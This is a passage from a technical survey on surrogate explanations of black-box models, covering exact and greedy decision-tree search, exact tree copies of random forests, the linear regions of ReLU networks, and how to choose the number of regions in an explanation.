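The need to query $f$ matters less if the aim is to choose which predictions to explain. Ahuja and colleagues suggest using LIME to explain the prediction at the centre of each region. They compared four points chosen this way with four chosen by the method of Ribeiro and colleagues and four chosen at random, using the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour among the other three. For the predicted values, the average distance was 8.69 for PLLI, 4.38 for the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, and 3.87 for random choice. Much of that lead arises because PLLI is designed to draw its points from different output intervals.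 For the features, the average distance was only slightly higher for PLLI (3.80) than for random choice (3.75).

The analyst could give a loan officer a rule for who belongs in which region by fitting a small tree that predicts the interval from the features. But every input the tree puts in the wrong interval would get the wrong formula, so the combined surrogate would no longer have the fidelity PLLI optimised.

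## How is the best partition found when there are several features?

The dynamic programming recursion needs a list of points in which every possible region is an unbroken stretch. Sorting the points by a single feature or by the output of $f$ gives such a list, but with several features there is generally no such list. Suppose four applicants cover every combination of low or high income and low or high debt. A cut on income pairs the two low earners and the two high earners, and a cut on debt makes two different pairs. All four pairs would have to be neighbours in the list, but a list of four has only three pairs of neighbours.

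There are also far more possible regions. With one feature, a list of 1,000 points has about 500,000 stretches. With five features, a box combines one stretch from each, which allows up to $3 \times 10^{28}$ boxes, though many of them contain the same points. Exact methods usually search only among trees, which rules out some divisions into boxes. For example, no tree can produce four rectangles arranged in a pinwheel around a fifth, because any cut across the whole space would split one of them.

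### What the hardness result covers

Papers on exact trees usually cite *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976). Hyafil and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some tree of yes-or-no questions can identify an unknown object from a known set with an average number of questions below a given limit. Every object needs its own leaf, so all such trees have the same number of leaves. The goal for a surrogate is instead the lowest error with a limited number of leaves.

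This problem is hard too, because solving it would also solve the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose $f$ outputs 0 for one applicant, who answers "no" to every available question, and 1 for everyone else. In a tree that reproduces these outputs exactly, every other applicant must answer "yes" to some question on the path to the first applicant's leaf, or they would land in the same leaf. Conversely, if a set of questions gets at least one "yes" from every other applicant, a tree can reproduce the outputs by asking those questions in turn and predicting 1 at the first "yes". The smallest exact tree therefore uses the smallest such set, and finding that set is the set cover problem. An algorithm that always found the lowest squared error for a given number of leaves would reveal this tree, because it is the smallest with an error of zero.

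Both results concern the worst case, for trees whose size can grow with the problem. If the depth is fixed, the number of trees grows only as a power of the number of points. It can still be large: Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025), in *RS-ORT*, calculate that a dataset with 1,030 points and eight features allows up to 139 billion trees of depth two. But a program doesn't have to list them all, because after the first cut it can find the best second cut on each side separately. There are at most 8,232 first cuts, with at most 8,224 second cuts below each, so the program has to check at most about 68 million cuts.

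Typical cases of an NP-hard problem can still be solvable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that general-purpose solvers for problems with yes-or-no decisions have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

### Where greedy cutting fails

With constant leaves, no first cut improves the fit to the product $x_1x_2$, but two levels of cuts do. Cutting $x_1$ at 0 and then $x_2$ at 0 on both sides gives the four quarters of the square. The output averages $1/4$ in two of them and $-1/4$ in the other two, so the four constants account for a variance of $1/16$ out of $1/9$. R-squared is

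$$\frac{1/16}{1/9} = \frac{9}{16} = 0.5625,$$

and no other tree of depth two with constant leaves does better.

A greedy algorithm that requires a minimum gain stops at the root with an R-squared of 0. If it cuts anyway, at an arbitrary point $x_1 = c$, its second level of cuts will correctly divide $x_2$ at 0, and R-squared will be $0.5625(1-c^2)$, which is 0.42 for $c = 0.5$ but only 0.11 for $c = 0.9$. If there is also an irrelevant third feature and the first cut falls on it, the original problem recurs in both halves, and the second level of cuts gains nothing.

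*Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) describes the same failure for yes-or-no features. Suppose there are $n$ features, and the output depends only on whether two of them agree. The best tree has four leaves, but every first cut has zero gain. A greedy algorithm may therefore cut on the irrelevant features first and grow on the order of $2^n$ leaves ($2^{20}$ is about a million) before it does better than guessing.

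Real models may rarely behave like this, so Blanc and colleagues also study monotone functions, where changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never lowers the output. Let $s$ be the number of leaves in the smallest exact tree. They prove that for some monotone functions, CART, C4.5 and all similar greedy algorithms need at least

$$s^{\tilde{\Omega}(\sqrt[4]{\log s})}$$

leaves to bring the error below a fixed level. The symbol $\tilde{\Omega}$ hides constants and slowly growing factors. The exponent increases with $s$, so no fixed power of $s$, such as $s^2$ or $s^{10}$, is always enough.

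Their upper bounds apply to a greedy algorithm that cuts on the most influential feature, the one most likely to change the output when reversed. For a monotone function and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs no more than $s^{O(\sqrt{\log s}/\varepsilon)}$ leaves. A weaker bound holds for functions that aren't monotone. In the example with two agreeing features, the algorithm finds the four-leaf tree.

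The algorithm measures a feature's influence by comparing the outputs of $f$ at inputs that differ only in that feature. Ordinary datasets seldom contain such pairs, so the algorithm needs to query $f$, which *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) treats as a serious practical limitation. This limitation matters much less for a surrogate, because the analyst can query the black-box model.

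These upper bounds assume that a tree with $s$ leaves reproduces $f$ exactly, which is unlikely for a small surrogate. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) drops this assumption and describes monotone functions that some tree with $s$ leaves gets wrong for at most 1 per cent of inputs. For these functions, any greedy top-down algorithm needs $s^{\tilde{\Omega}(\log s)}$ leaves to reduce its error even to 49 per cent, when guessing would give 50. An analyst can't use the theorems to calculate how much an eight-leaf greedy tree loses on a particular model, because they leave constants unspecified and concern specially constructed functions.

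### Exact search over trees

Exact tree search replaces the stretches of the one-dimensional recursion with sets of points. Let $G(S)$ be the loss of the best local model on a set $S$, and let $T(S,d)$ be the lowest loss of any tree of depth at most $d$ on that set. Then $T(S,0) = G(S)$, and for larger $d$

$$T(S,d) = \min\Big\{\, G(S),\ \min_{\text{cuts}} \big[\, T(S_{\text{left}},d-1) + T(S_{\text{right}},d-1) \,\big] \Big\}.$$

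The best tree is either a single leaf or the best cut with the best tree on each side. As before, the recursion is exact because the loss on one side doesn't depend on how the tree divides the other.

Two techniques reduce the computation. The algorithm stores the solution to each subproblem, because different cuts can lead to the same set of points. The applicants with low debt and low income are the same people whichever feature the tree cuts first, so the algorithm solves their subproblem only once for each depth. It also uses lower bounds to discard parts of the search. If the best tree so far has a loss of 10, and the left side of a new candidate must have a loss of at least 11, the algorithm can skip the right side.

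*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) uses a bound to discard many thresholds at once. Suppose the best tree so far makes 10 errors, and the best tree whose first cut is at an income of 40 thousand makes 25. Moving that cut past $k$ people can remove at most $k$ errors. No threshold within 15 people of that cut can therefore improve on 10 errors, so the algorithm skips them all.

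Their algorithm, ConTree, considers every threshold of a numerical feature and minimises the number of misclassified points. They tested it on 16 datasets with a limit of four hours. For every dataset, it found the best tree of depth two in at most 0.3 seconds and the best tree of depth three in at most 136 seconds. At depth three, an earlier exact method for numerical features took on average 63 times as long. At depth four, ConTree finished for 12 of the 16. The table gives some of the times in seconds. In the last column, the search could stop once it had proved that its tree's accuracy was within one percentage point of the best.

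| Dataset | Points | Features | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 4, within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1,097 | 4 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Skin | 196,045 | 3 | 10 | 211 | 5 |
| Rice | 3,048 | 7 | 12 | 2,215 | 231 |
| Steel faults | 1,552 | 27 | 55 | 12,331 | 8,592 |
| Pulsars | 14,318 | 8 | 74 | over 4 hours | 191 |
| EEG | 11,984 | 14 | 136 | over 4 hours | over 4 hours |

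The skin data has over a hundred times as many points as the steel data, but the search took a small fraction of the time, probably because the skin data has only three features. Much of the search time goes into proving that a tree is the best rather than finding it. Brita and colleagues tracked the search over time on four datasets at depth four, and on three of them it found a good tree early.

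### A bound from the one-dimensional problem

Squared error makes bounding harder. Moving one point across a cut changes the number of errors by at most one, but it can change the squared error by a large amount. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees*, obtain a better bound from the one-dimensional grouping problem. Their algorithm, OSRT, fits trees with constant leaves and minimises

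$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of leaves}),$$

where $y_i$ is the target value for point $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the tree's prediction, and $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf.

A tree with $C$ leaves divides the points into $C$ groups, so its squared error can't be lower than that of the best division of the target values into $C$ groups when the features are ignored. Dynamic programming finds that division quickly. Suppose part of a tree still has to divide the six points from the earlier example, with values 1 to 6. The lowest squared error for three groups was 1.5, so no three leaves can do better, whatever the features are.

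The bound also has to allow for different numbers of leaves. If each leaf adds a penalty of 2, in units of total squared error, the lowest totals of error and penalty for one, two, three and four groups are 19.5, 8, 7.5 and 9. The six points will therefore add at least 7.5 to the objective. If adding 7.5 to the total for the finished leaves gives more than the objective of the best tree found so far, OSRT abandons that part of the search. It doesn't have to try every number of groups, because each additional group reduces the error by no more than the one before, and it can stop once the reduction is less than the penalty for a leaf.

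Zhang and colleagues tighten the bound by keeping points with identical features in the same group, since no tree can separate them. With their bound, the search on aerofoil noise data finished in less than a quarter of the time it took with an older bound that used only such points.

OSRT can also run without a depth limit, which can change the result. On a small dataset about servo motors, the best tree of depth at most four had five leaves and an R-squared of 0.70 on the training data. With the same penalty per leaf but no depth limit, the best tree had six leaves and an R-squared of 0.75.

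### Exact trees with linear leaves

van den Bos, van der Linden and Demirović (2024), in *Piecewise Constant and Linear Regression Trees*, speed up the bottom two levels of the search. As in the one-dimensional recursion, a constant leaf's squared error follows from the number of points, the sum of their values and the sum of the squares. For two yes-or-no questions, A and B, the algorithm needs these totals for all the points, for those that answer "yes" to A, for those that answer "yes" to B, and for those that answer "yes" to both. It gets the rest by subtraction. For example, the total for "A but not B" is the total for A minus the total for both. After one pass through the data, it can calculate the loss of every tree of depth two without looking at the points again.

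With this shortcut, their method was on average 18 times faster than OSRT, and 131 times faster for trees of depth three. The shortcut also works when each leaf is a linear model with one feature, though it then needs three more totals per feature. That version was almost as fast as the one with constant leaves. Van den Bos and colleagues have no such shortcut for linear models with several features, so they fit those leaves with an iterative algorithm.

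The choice of local model can matter more than extra depth. On the 1,503-point aerofoil data, a single linear formula had an R-squared of 0.51 on held-out data. An exact tree with constants in its leaves and up to five levels of cuts reached 0.67. Trees with linear formulas in their leaves and up to four levels reached 0.72 when each formula used one feature and 0.89 when it could use all of them. A tree with four levels has at most 16 leaves, compared with 32 for five levels, but a linear formula that uses all the features takes longer to read than a constant.

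These figures compare predictions with real measurements, not with a black-box model. They also come from small problems. Neither the constant nor the linear version finished within the experiment's time limit on a dataset of Seoul bicycle rentals with 8,760 points and 57 yes-or-no questions.

### Questions chosen in advance

OSRT and the methods of van den Bos and colleagues accept only yes-or-no features. Before the search starts, the analyst has to replace a numeric feature such as income with questions like "Is income below 50 thousand?", and the tree can use only the thresholds in those questions. To choose the thresholds, Zhang and colleagues divide each feature's range into buckets, for example four per feature. Van den Bos and colleagues fit a greedy tree to each feature on its own and keep up to ten of its thresholds.

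The choice of questions can lower the fidelity of the best available tree. If the analyst divides each feature of the product into three equal buckets, the only thresholds are $-1/3$ and $1/3$. The best tree of depth two then has an R-squared of

$$0.5625 \times \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\Big)^2 = 0.44$$

instead of 0.5625. The solver will correctly certify this tree as the best one for its list of questions, but a better threshold was never on the list. Choosing thresholds with a separate tree for each feature doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a tree that sees only one feature of the product has nothing to guide it. With ten thresholds, one may still land close to 0 by luck.

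On real data, the accuracy lost by considering only some thresholds varies. For trees of depth three, Brita and colleagues found that considering every threshold raised test accuracy by an average of only 0.7 per cent compared with exact trees that used a coarse list of questions. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues found a larger difference for regression. Their solver, RS-ORT, uses constant leaves and considers every threshold. On insurance data, its tree of depth two had lower training and test error than OSRT's trees of depths two to five, which used a prepared list of questions. On the Seoul data, it was comparable to OSRT at depth three.

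RS-ORT searches over the features and thresholds in the tree and calculates the leaf constants directly, so the number of decisions doesn't grow with the number of points. For eight of ten datasets, it proved that its tree of depth two was the best. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues also claim a provably optimal tree for household electricity data with about two million rows, but in their results a 33 per cent gap remained between the solution and the lower bound after four hours.

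RS-ORT's run times are long for such small trees. It took 631 seconds on the dataset with 1,030 points and eight features, and the experiments used between 40 and 200 processor cores for most datasets. A compiled program using running sums could check the 68 million cuts counted earlier in seconds on a single core, so finding depth-two regression trees probably takes less computation than RS-ORT used.

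### How much better is the best tree?

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) compares exact and greedy methods for classification. On average, exact methods produced smaller and more accurate trees, provided that the researchers tuned the methods' settings. This advantage did not shrink with more data, and exact methods were no more prone to overfitting. In experiments by Brita and colleagues, exact trees of depth three had, on average, a test accuracy 5 per cent higher than CART's.

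A surrogate fitted to numerical outputs may gain less from an exact method. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* attributes much of the advantage of exact methods to minimising the number of errors directly, while greedy methods minimise a substitute such as Gini impurity. When the loss is squared error, CART already chooses each cut by how much it reduces that loss, so the remaining advantage of an exact method is that it looks more than one cut ahead.

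Results for regression fit this explanation. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues report that, at depth two, CART and RS-ORT had the same training error, to the precision given, on five of the ten datasets. The largest improvement was on steel industry data, where RS-ORT's exact search reduced the root mean squared error by 9 per cent, from 8.42 to 7.66. The improvement was about as large on test data.

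Van den Bos and colleagues report test results on 11 datasets for depth-five trees with constant leaves, built either by CART or by their exact method. The exact trees had an R-squared about 0.02 higher on average, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. They did better on six datasets and worse on three. On the servo data, though, the exact tree had an R-squared of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for CART. CART could use every threshold while the exact method could use only those on its prepared list, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

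Zhang and colleagues had reported a clearer advantage, with OSRT generalising better than CART, GUIDE and other methods. Van den Bos and colleagues question this result because the earlier experiments gave all the methods the same coarse yes-or-no questions, which handicapped those that can choose their own thresholds. They add that the experiments evaluated GUIDE incorrectly and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

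The exact linear trees of van den Bos and colleagues did significantly better than GUIDE's linear trees. On the aerofoil data, the exact trees had an R-squared of 0.89 and GUIDE's had 0.85 when the leaves could use all the features. The study didn't include SLIM.

### Fitting an exact partition to a black box

An analyst can use any of these solvers to build a surrogate by replacing each label $y_i$ with the black box's output $f(x_i)$. The algorithm stays the same, but its guarantee now applies to how closely the surrogate matches $f$ on the queried points. ConTree can fit only the classes that $f$ assigns, while the regression solvers can also fit its probabilities or other numerical outputs.

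More data helps because even an exact tree can be the best on its sample by chance. Van den Bos and colleagues found that run time grew in proportion to the number of points, but much faster with the number of features. An analyst can therefore query the model many times, but may have to leave out features or limit the tree's depth.

Vidal and Ferry recommend comparing heuristic solutions with known optima or bounds, at least on smaller problems. For surrogate trees, this would mean fitting a greedy tree and an exact tree of the same size to the outputs of one black-box model and comparing their fidelity on new inputs. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025) came close to this in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*. They used a general-purpose solver to fit small trees to a black-box model's predictions, but allowed only the thresholds that appeared in a greedy tree with 30 leaves.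 They didn't report the fidelity of a greedy tree of the same size, so their results don't show how much the solver improved fidelity.

Their trees served as a baseline for a different kind of partition, in which every region must be connected on a map. For example, an insurer might want to divide a state into a few zones with similar predicted risk. If similar predictions were the only requirement, dynamic programming would find the best grouping, but a zone might consist of places scattered all over the state. Trees avoid this, but they can divide a map only along lines of latitude and longitude, so they usually can't follow a coastline closely.

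Shikuri and Fujisawa instead link each location to its neighbours in a network. A zone is valid only if a path of links within it connects any two of its locations. The solver then looks for the valid zones that give the lowest squared error between the predictions and their zone's average.

The black-box model was a Gaussian process, which predicts a value at one location from observations at others. It predicted house prices and incomes in California, and expected rates of loss from natural hazards to buildings and agriculture in eight southeastern states. For each surrogate, Shikuri and Fujisawa generated 100,000 locations, too many for an exact search. They therefore first merged the locations into 30 connected groups with similar predictions, then searched for the best way to combine the groups. Merging also prevents a thin chain of locations from joining two distant areas into one zone.

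The table gives the approximate R-squared for four regions, calculated from their average errors. The heuristic zones come from Shikuri and Fujisawa's merging method, which they ran until four groups remained.

| Prediction | Tree | Heuristic zones | Optimised zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Income | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Building losses | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Agricultural losses | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

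Most of the improvement over the tree came from allowing regions of any connected shape, and the exact search added only about 0.03 to R-squared. The exact search helped much more when there were only two zones for building losses, raising R-squared from 0.40 to 0.66.

The optimised zones are the best combination of the 30 groups, but they may not be the best partition of the original locations. Shikuri and Fujisawa calculate a limit on how much merging the locations into groups could have reduced fidelity. For building losses with four zones, the limit means that a better partition could have an R-squared of up to 0.95, compared with the 0.82 they found. The zones also have irregular borders, so an insurer would have to publish a map, whereas a few conditions on latitude and longitude would fully describe the tree's regions.

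## How many regions should the explanation have?

Exact search requires the analyst to choose either a limit on the number of leaves or a penalty for each leaf. A useful starting point is the number of regions needed to reproduce the black-box model exactly. This number is finite for random forests and many neural networks, because these models already consist of pieces with a simple formula in each.

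### An exact copy of a forest

A random forest compares features only with the thresholds in its trees. These thresholds divide the input space into box-shaped cells, and the forest gives the same prediction everywhere inside a cell. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) uses these cells to find the smallest single tree that assigns the same class as the forest to every possible input. The name comes from Breiman and Shang, whose born-again trees only approximate a forest. Finding the exact tree requires knowing the forest's thresholds, so the method does not work on a forest that can only be queried.

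The method is dynamic programming over boxes of neighbouring cells. Let $\Phi(B)$ be the depth of the shallowest exact tree for a box $B$. If all the cells in $B$ have the same class, $\Phi(B) = 0$. Otherwise

$$\Phi(B) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \big[\, 1 + \max\{\Phi(B_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(B_{\text{right}})\} \,\big].$$

A box never needs a deeper tree than any box that contains it. Moving a cut to the right enlarges the left part and shrinks the right part, so the depth needed never decreases on the left and never increases on the right. The algorithm can therefore find the best threshold for each feature by binary search instead of trying them all.

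There can still be far too many boxes. A feature with $H$ thresholds contributes a factor of $(H+1)(H+2)/2$, so ten features with nine thresholds each give about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ boxes. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a given tree matches the forest everywhere is too. In practice, their bounds rule out most boxes.

Reproducing a small forest exactly can require a large tree. Suppose a forest has three trees that each test one condition: whether income is below 50 thousand, whether debt is above 40 per cent of income, and whether the current job is less than a year old. The forest rejects an applicant if at least two conditions hold. A single tree can test the first two conditions, then the third only if the first two results differ. This takes six leaves, the same as the three small trees together. With a majority vote of 11 one-test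 trees on 11 different features, the forest has 22 leaves, but the smallest exact tree has 924 because it must keep testing features until six results agree. Reproducing the number of votes as well as the decision would take 2,048 leaves.

Vidal and colleagues divided the numerical features into ten bands, then tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs.

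| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest exact tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 227 | 567 | 33 |

For the three largest datasets, a single tree can copy the forest exactly with fewer leaves than the forest itself has, and 12 leaves are enough for the pulsar dataset. Exact copies need more leaves for the small datasets. Vidal and colleagues observe that a forest trained on more data has fewer distinct thresholds, because its trees vary less.

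Each training set had about 615 patients, so at least 1,600 of the breast cancer tree's 2,279 leaves contained none of them. Some of those leaves may cover combinations that cannot occur, such as pregnant men, an example from Vidal and colleagues. They prune the tree from the bottom up, removing every cut that has training points on only one side. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all the training data, but may differ elsewhere. Its average accuracy on held-out data was 0.803, compared with 0.804 for the forest, but these figures don't measure fidelity, so the two may still disagree about some cases.

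Some more recent methods also give up exactness where there is no data. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method that removes trees from a forest and reweights the rest without changing any prediction. Two 2026 successors preserve predictions only for plausible inputs, and one of them also allows changes where the original forest's prediction was uncertain. All three produce a smaller forest rather than a single tree.

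The ten-tree forests are tiny by current standards, and the time needed to find an exact tree grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes on the breast cancer data, which has nine features. A heuristic version took about a second. Its trees are still guaranteed to copy the forest exactly, but they had on average 20 per cent more leaves than necessary.

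### The linear pieces of a neural network

Many neural networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, every step in the network is linear, and so is the output. A ReLU network therefore has its own partition, with a linear formula for each pattern of active and inactive units. For example, two units can compute $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The first is active when $x > 0$ and the second when $x < 0$, which gives two regions where linear formulas reproduce the function exactly.

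The number of regions depends on what counts as one. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use. For a network with two inputs and six units, these definitions give 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions. There are 7 if every pattern of active units counts as a region, and 3 if only pieces with different output formulas do. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that exact counting is #P-hard under every definition, even with a single hidden layer, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist.

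With one hidden layer, each unit switches on along a flat boundary. Unless the boundaries line up in some special way, $n$ of them divide a space with $d$ features into

$$\sum_{s=0}^{d} \binom{n}{s}$$

regions, a formula from 1975 that Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extend to deeper networks. A layer of 100 units creates 5,051 regions with two features and about 19 trillion with ten.

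Deeper networks can have far more regions than a single layer with the same number of units, but trained ones usually don't. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. They found about as many regions as units, both before and after training, although the theoretical maximum grows exponentially with depth. Networks near that maximum are fragile. For example, a specially built network can produce a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth from only $3n+4$ units, but adding a little noise to its weights removes most of the teeth.

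In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. They found about half the square of the number of units, or 1,800 regions for three layers of 20 units, and training again changed the count little. These counts are small only compared with the maximum. The exponent rises with each added input dimension, so the whole space contains far more regions than any slice.

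The regions are also harder to describe than boxes. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) examines a network with five inputs and two layers of 20 units, trained to predict who is at risk in a COVID dataset. The number of regions fell during training, and at the end the most complicated region had 22 faces, which is few for a network with 40 units. But each face is an inequality that can involve all five features, whereas a box in five dimensions has at most ten faces, each a threshold on one feature.

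A surrogate with ten regions therefore can't copy a typical trained network exactly. It may still lose little fidelity, because neighbouring regions of the network may have almost the same formula, and merging them then barely changes the predictions.

### How fast the error falls

Take $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, cut into $K$ equal pieces with a line in each. In a piece of width $h$ that starts at $a$, write $x = a + hu$, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1. Then

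$$x^2 = a^2 + 2ahu + h^2u^2.$$

A line reproduces the first two terms exactly. The best line for $u^2$ is $u - \frac{1}{6}$, and the mean of $(u^2 - u + \frac{1}{6})^2$ is $1/180$. Since $h = 1/K$, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{h^4}{180} = \frac{1}{180K^4}.$$

The variance of $x^2$ is $4/45$, so R-squared is $1 - 1/(16K^4)$. It rises from 0.9375 with one piece to 0.9961 with two. A network might well use 100 linear pieces to compute this function, but increasing the number from two to 100 would explain only the last 0.4 per cent of the variance.

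The error falls more slowly for the product $x_1x_2$. In a strip of width $w$, the squared error of the best linear formula is $w^2/36$, as calculated for the first cut. With $m$ equal strips across the square, $w = 2/m$, the error is $1/(9m^2)$, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}.$$

Cutting both features instead of one makes no difference here. Any grid of $K$ equal boxes has an R-squared of $1 - 1/K^2$, so the four quarters of the square have the same R-squared as four strips.

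| Equal regions | $x^2$, constant pieces | $x^2$, linear pieces | $x_1x_2$, linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.9961 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.9992 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.923 | 0.9998 | 0.938 |
| 8 | 0.981 | 0.99998 | 0.984 |

The values in all three columns rise quickly at first and then level off. This is the best case for a readable surrogate, because a few regions capture most of what any number of regions could.

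With more features, the explanation needs more regions to reach the same accuracy. If a smooth function curves in all $d$ features, halving the widths of the boxes divides the squared error of linear local models by about 16 but requires $2^d$ times as many boxes. With $K$ regions, the squared error is therefore roughly proportional to $K^{-4/d}$. Doubling the number of regions divides the error by 16 with one feature, halves it with four, and lowers it by only about a quarter with ten.

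The function $x_1^2 + \dots + x_{10}^2$, with independent features spread uniformly from 0 to 1, shows how severe this is. A single linear formula has an R-squared of 0.9375, as it did for $x^2$ alone, but reaching 0.9961 takes 1,024 equal boxes. The first cut improves the fit for only one of the ten features, so it raises R-squared only to 0.943. An additive local model would reproduce the function in a single region because the function has no interactions. So when the error falls very slowly as regions are added, the analyst should try a richer local model before a larger partition.

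Black-box models often depend strongly on only a few features, in which case the number of those features replaces $d$. They can also be rougher than the functions they were trained on. For the smooth function in the comparison by Herbinger and colleagues, the same calculation predicts an R-squared of 0.999 with 14 linear regions, but SLIM's trees of about that size reached 0.991. The black box was a set of boosted trees, which approximates a smooth surface with many small steps.

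In 2021, Poyiadzi and colleagues studied the same trade-off experimentally. On a toy classifier with two features, a global surrogate tree with seven leaves agreed with the black-box model on 92 per cent of the points in a grid. They describe such results with a Pareto frontier, the set of surrogates for which no alternative is both simpler and more faithful.

They also illustrated that a smaller area allows a simpler or more faithful surrogate. For a neural network that separates two circular classes, they fitted trees to points sampled from smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of one input. When tree size was not limited, the trees stayed faithful and became simpler as the neighbourhood shrank. For diabetes data, they used logistic regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero. Smaller neighbourhoods generally gave higher agreement with fewer non-zero coefficients. All the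 examples except the diabetes data are artificial, so the study doesn't show how steep the trade-off is for real models.

### Counting more than the leaves

The number of regions is a poor measure of an explanation's length when the local models differ. The Boston experiment of Ahuja and colleagues compared two surrogates with four regions each, one using linear models and the other using constants. Each linear model had 13 features and so 14 coefficients, including the intercept. The linear surrogate was more faithful, but its reader has to take in 56 fitted numbers instead of four.

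An analyst can instead compare surrogates of equal length. With four fitted numbers, two linear pieces reproduce $x^2$ with an R-squared of 0.996, while four constant pieces reach 0.923. The linear version also needs one cut rather than three.

Among the exact trees that van den Bos and colleagues fitted to the aerofoil data, the tree with one-feature linear formulas did better than the one with constant leaves (0.72 against 0.67). Both hold at most 32 fitted numbers, and the linear tree has about half as many cuts. So linear leaves can be worth their length if each formula is short. Four leaves that each used only two of the 13 Boston features would hold 12 coefficients instead of 56.

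Counting the numbers in an explanation is still a crude measure of how hard it is to understand. A coefficient is harder to interpret than a constant, because its effect depends on the feature's units and range. Twelve coefficients for the same two features are also easier to compare than twelve for eight features.

### Rules for choosing the number

The simplest rule is to fix $K$ in advance. The analyst chooses it based on how long an explanation the reader will tolerate, then reports the resulting fidelity. With four linear regions, the product has an R-squared of 0.94. But a fixed $K$ doesn't account for how much each added region improves fidelity. For $x^2$, the third and fourth regions add almost nothing, while for another model a fifth might have removed most of the remaining error.

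A penalty per leaf responds to the curve. Suppose each region of the product costs 0.01, measured as a share of the variance. The analyst minimises

$$\frac{1}{K^2} + 0.01K,$$

and the best whole number is 6, with an R-squared of 0.97. If the price falls to 0.001, the best number is 13. The size of the explanation therefore changes much less than the price does, which is convenient because nobody knows the right price. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, write LIME's objective as the complexity of the surrogate plus its loss, with no weight on either term. But complexity there is a count of coefficients, and the loss is a squared error whose size depends on the units of the output. Some exchange rate is unavoidable, and leaving it out of the formula only fixes it at 1.

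The tree with the lowest penalised loss is also the most faithful tree of its size, since a better one with the same number of leaves would have a lower total. But the most faithful tree of a given size may not have the lowest penalised loss under any penalty per leaf. For the product with constant leaves, the best R-squared is 0 with two leaves, 1/3 with three and 0.5625 with four. Any penalty low enough for three leaves to beat one is also low enough for four to beat three. An analyst who wants exactly three regions therefore has to limit the number of leaves directly instead of relying on the penalty.

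A minimum gain is applied to one cut at a time, while a penalty per leaf is applied to the whole division. In the product with linear leaves, the first cut gains 0.75 of the variance, each of the next two gains 0.094, and each of the four after that gains 0.012. A threshold of 0.10 therefore produces two regions, and a threshold of 0.09 produces four. With constant leaves, any minimum gain stops the tree at the root, but under a penalty of 0.1 per leaf the four quarters have a lower total than a single leaf, 0.84 compared with 1.10.

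Another way to choose the number of regions is to set a fidelity target and use as many regions as it takes to reach it. The product needs 5 linear regions for an R-squared of 0.95, 10 for 0.99 and 32 for 0.999. A target suits an auditor who can't accept a surrogate below a certain quality, but the resulting explanation may be too long for anyone to read. Perfect fidelity takes the most regions. Sokol and Flach explain an image classifier by hiding segments of a picture. For one of their pictures, which has 11 segments, a tree would need 2,048 leaves in the worst case to match the classifier on every combination of hidden segments.

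Yuan and colleagues let the user set a minimum fidelity and a maximum length for each rule. When both limits are strict, the rules may not cover every input. Leaving an input without a rule can be better than giving it an unreliable one, but the rules then no longer partition the inputs.

Cross-validation chooses the number of regions with the lowest held-out loss. Because the outputs of $f$ contain no noise, that loss usually keeps falling until the regions contain too few points. With 10,000 queries, cross-validation could select hundreds of strips for the product, and it would select more with more queries. It can therefore show how many regions the sample supports, but it can't determine how many a person should read.

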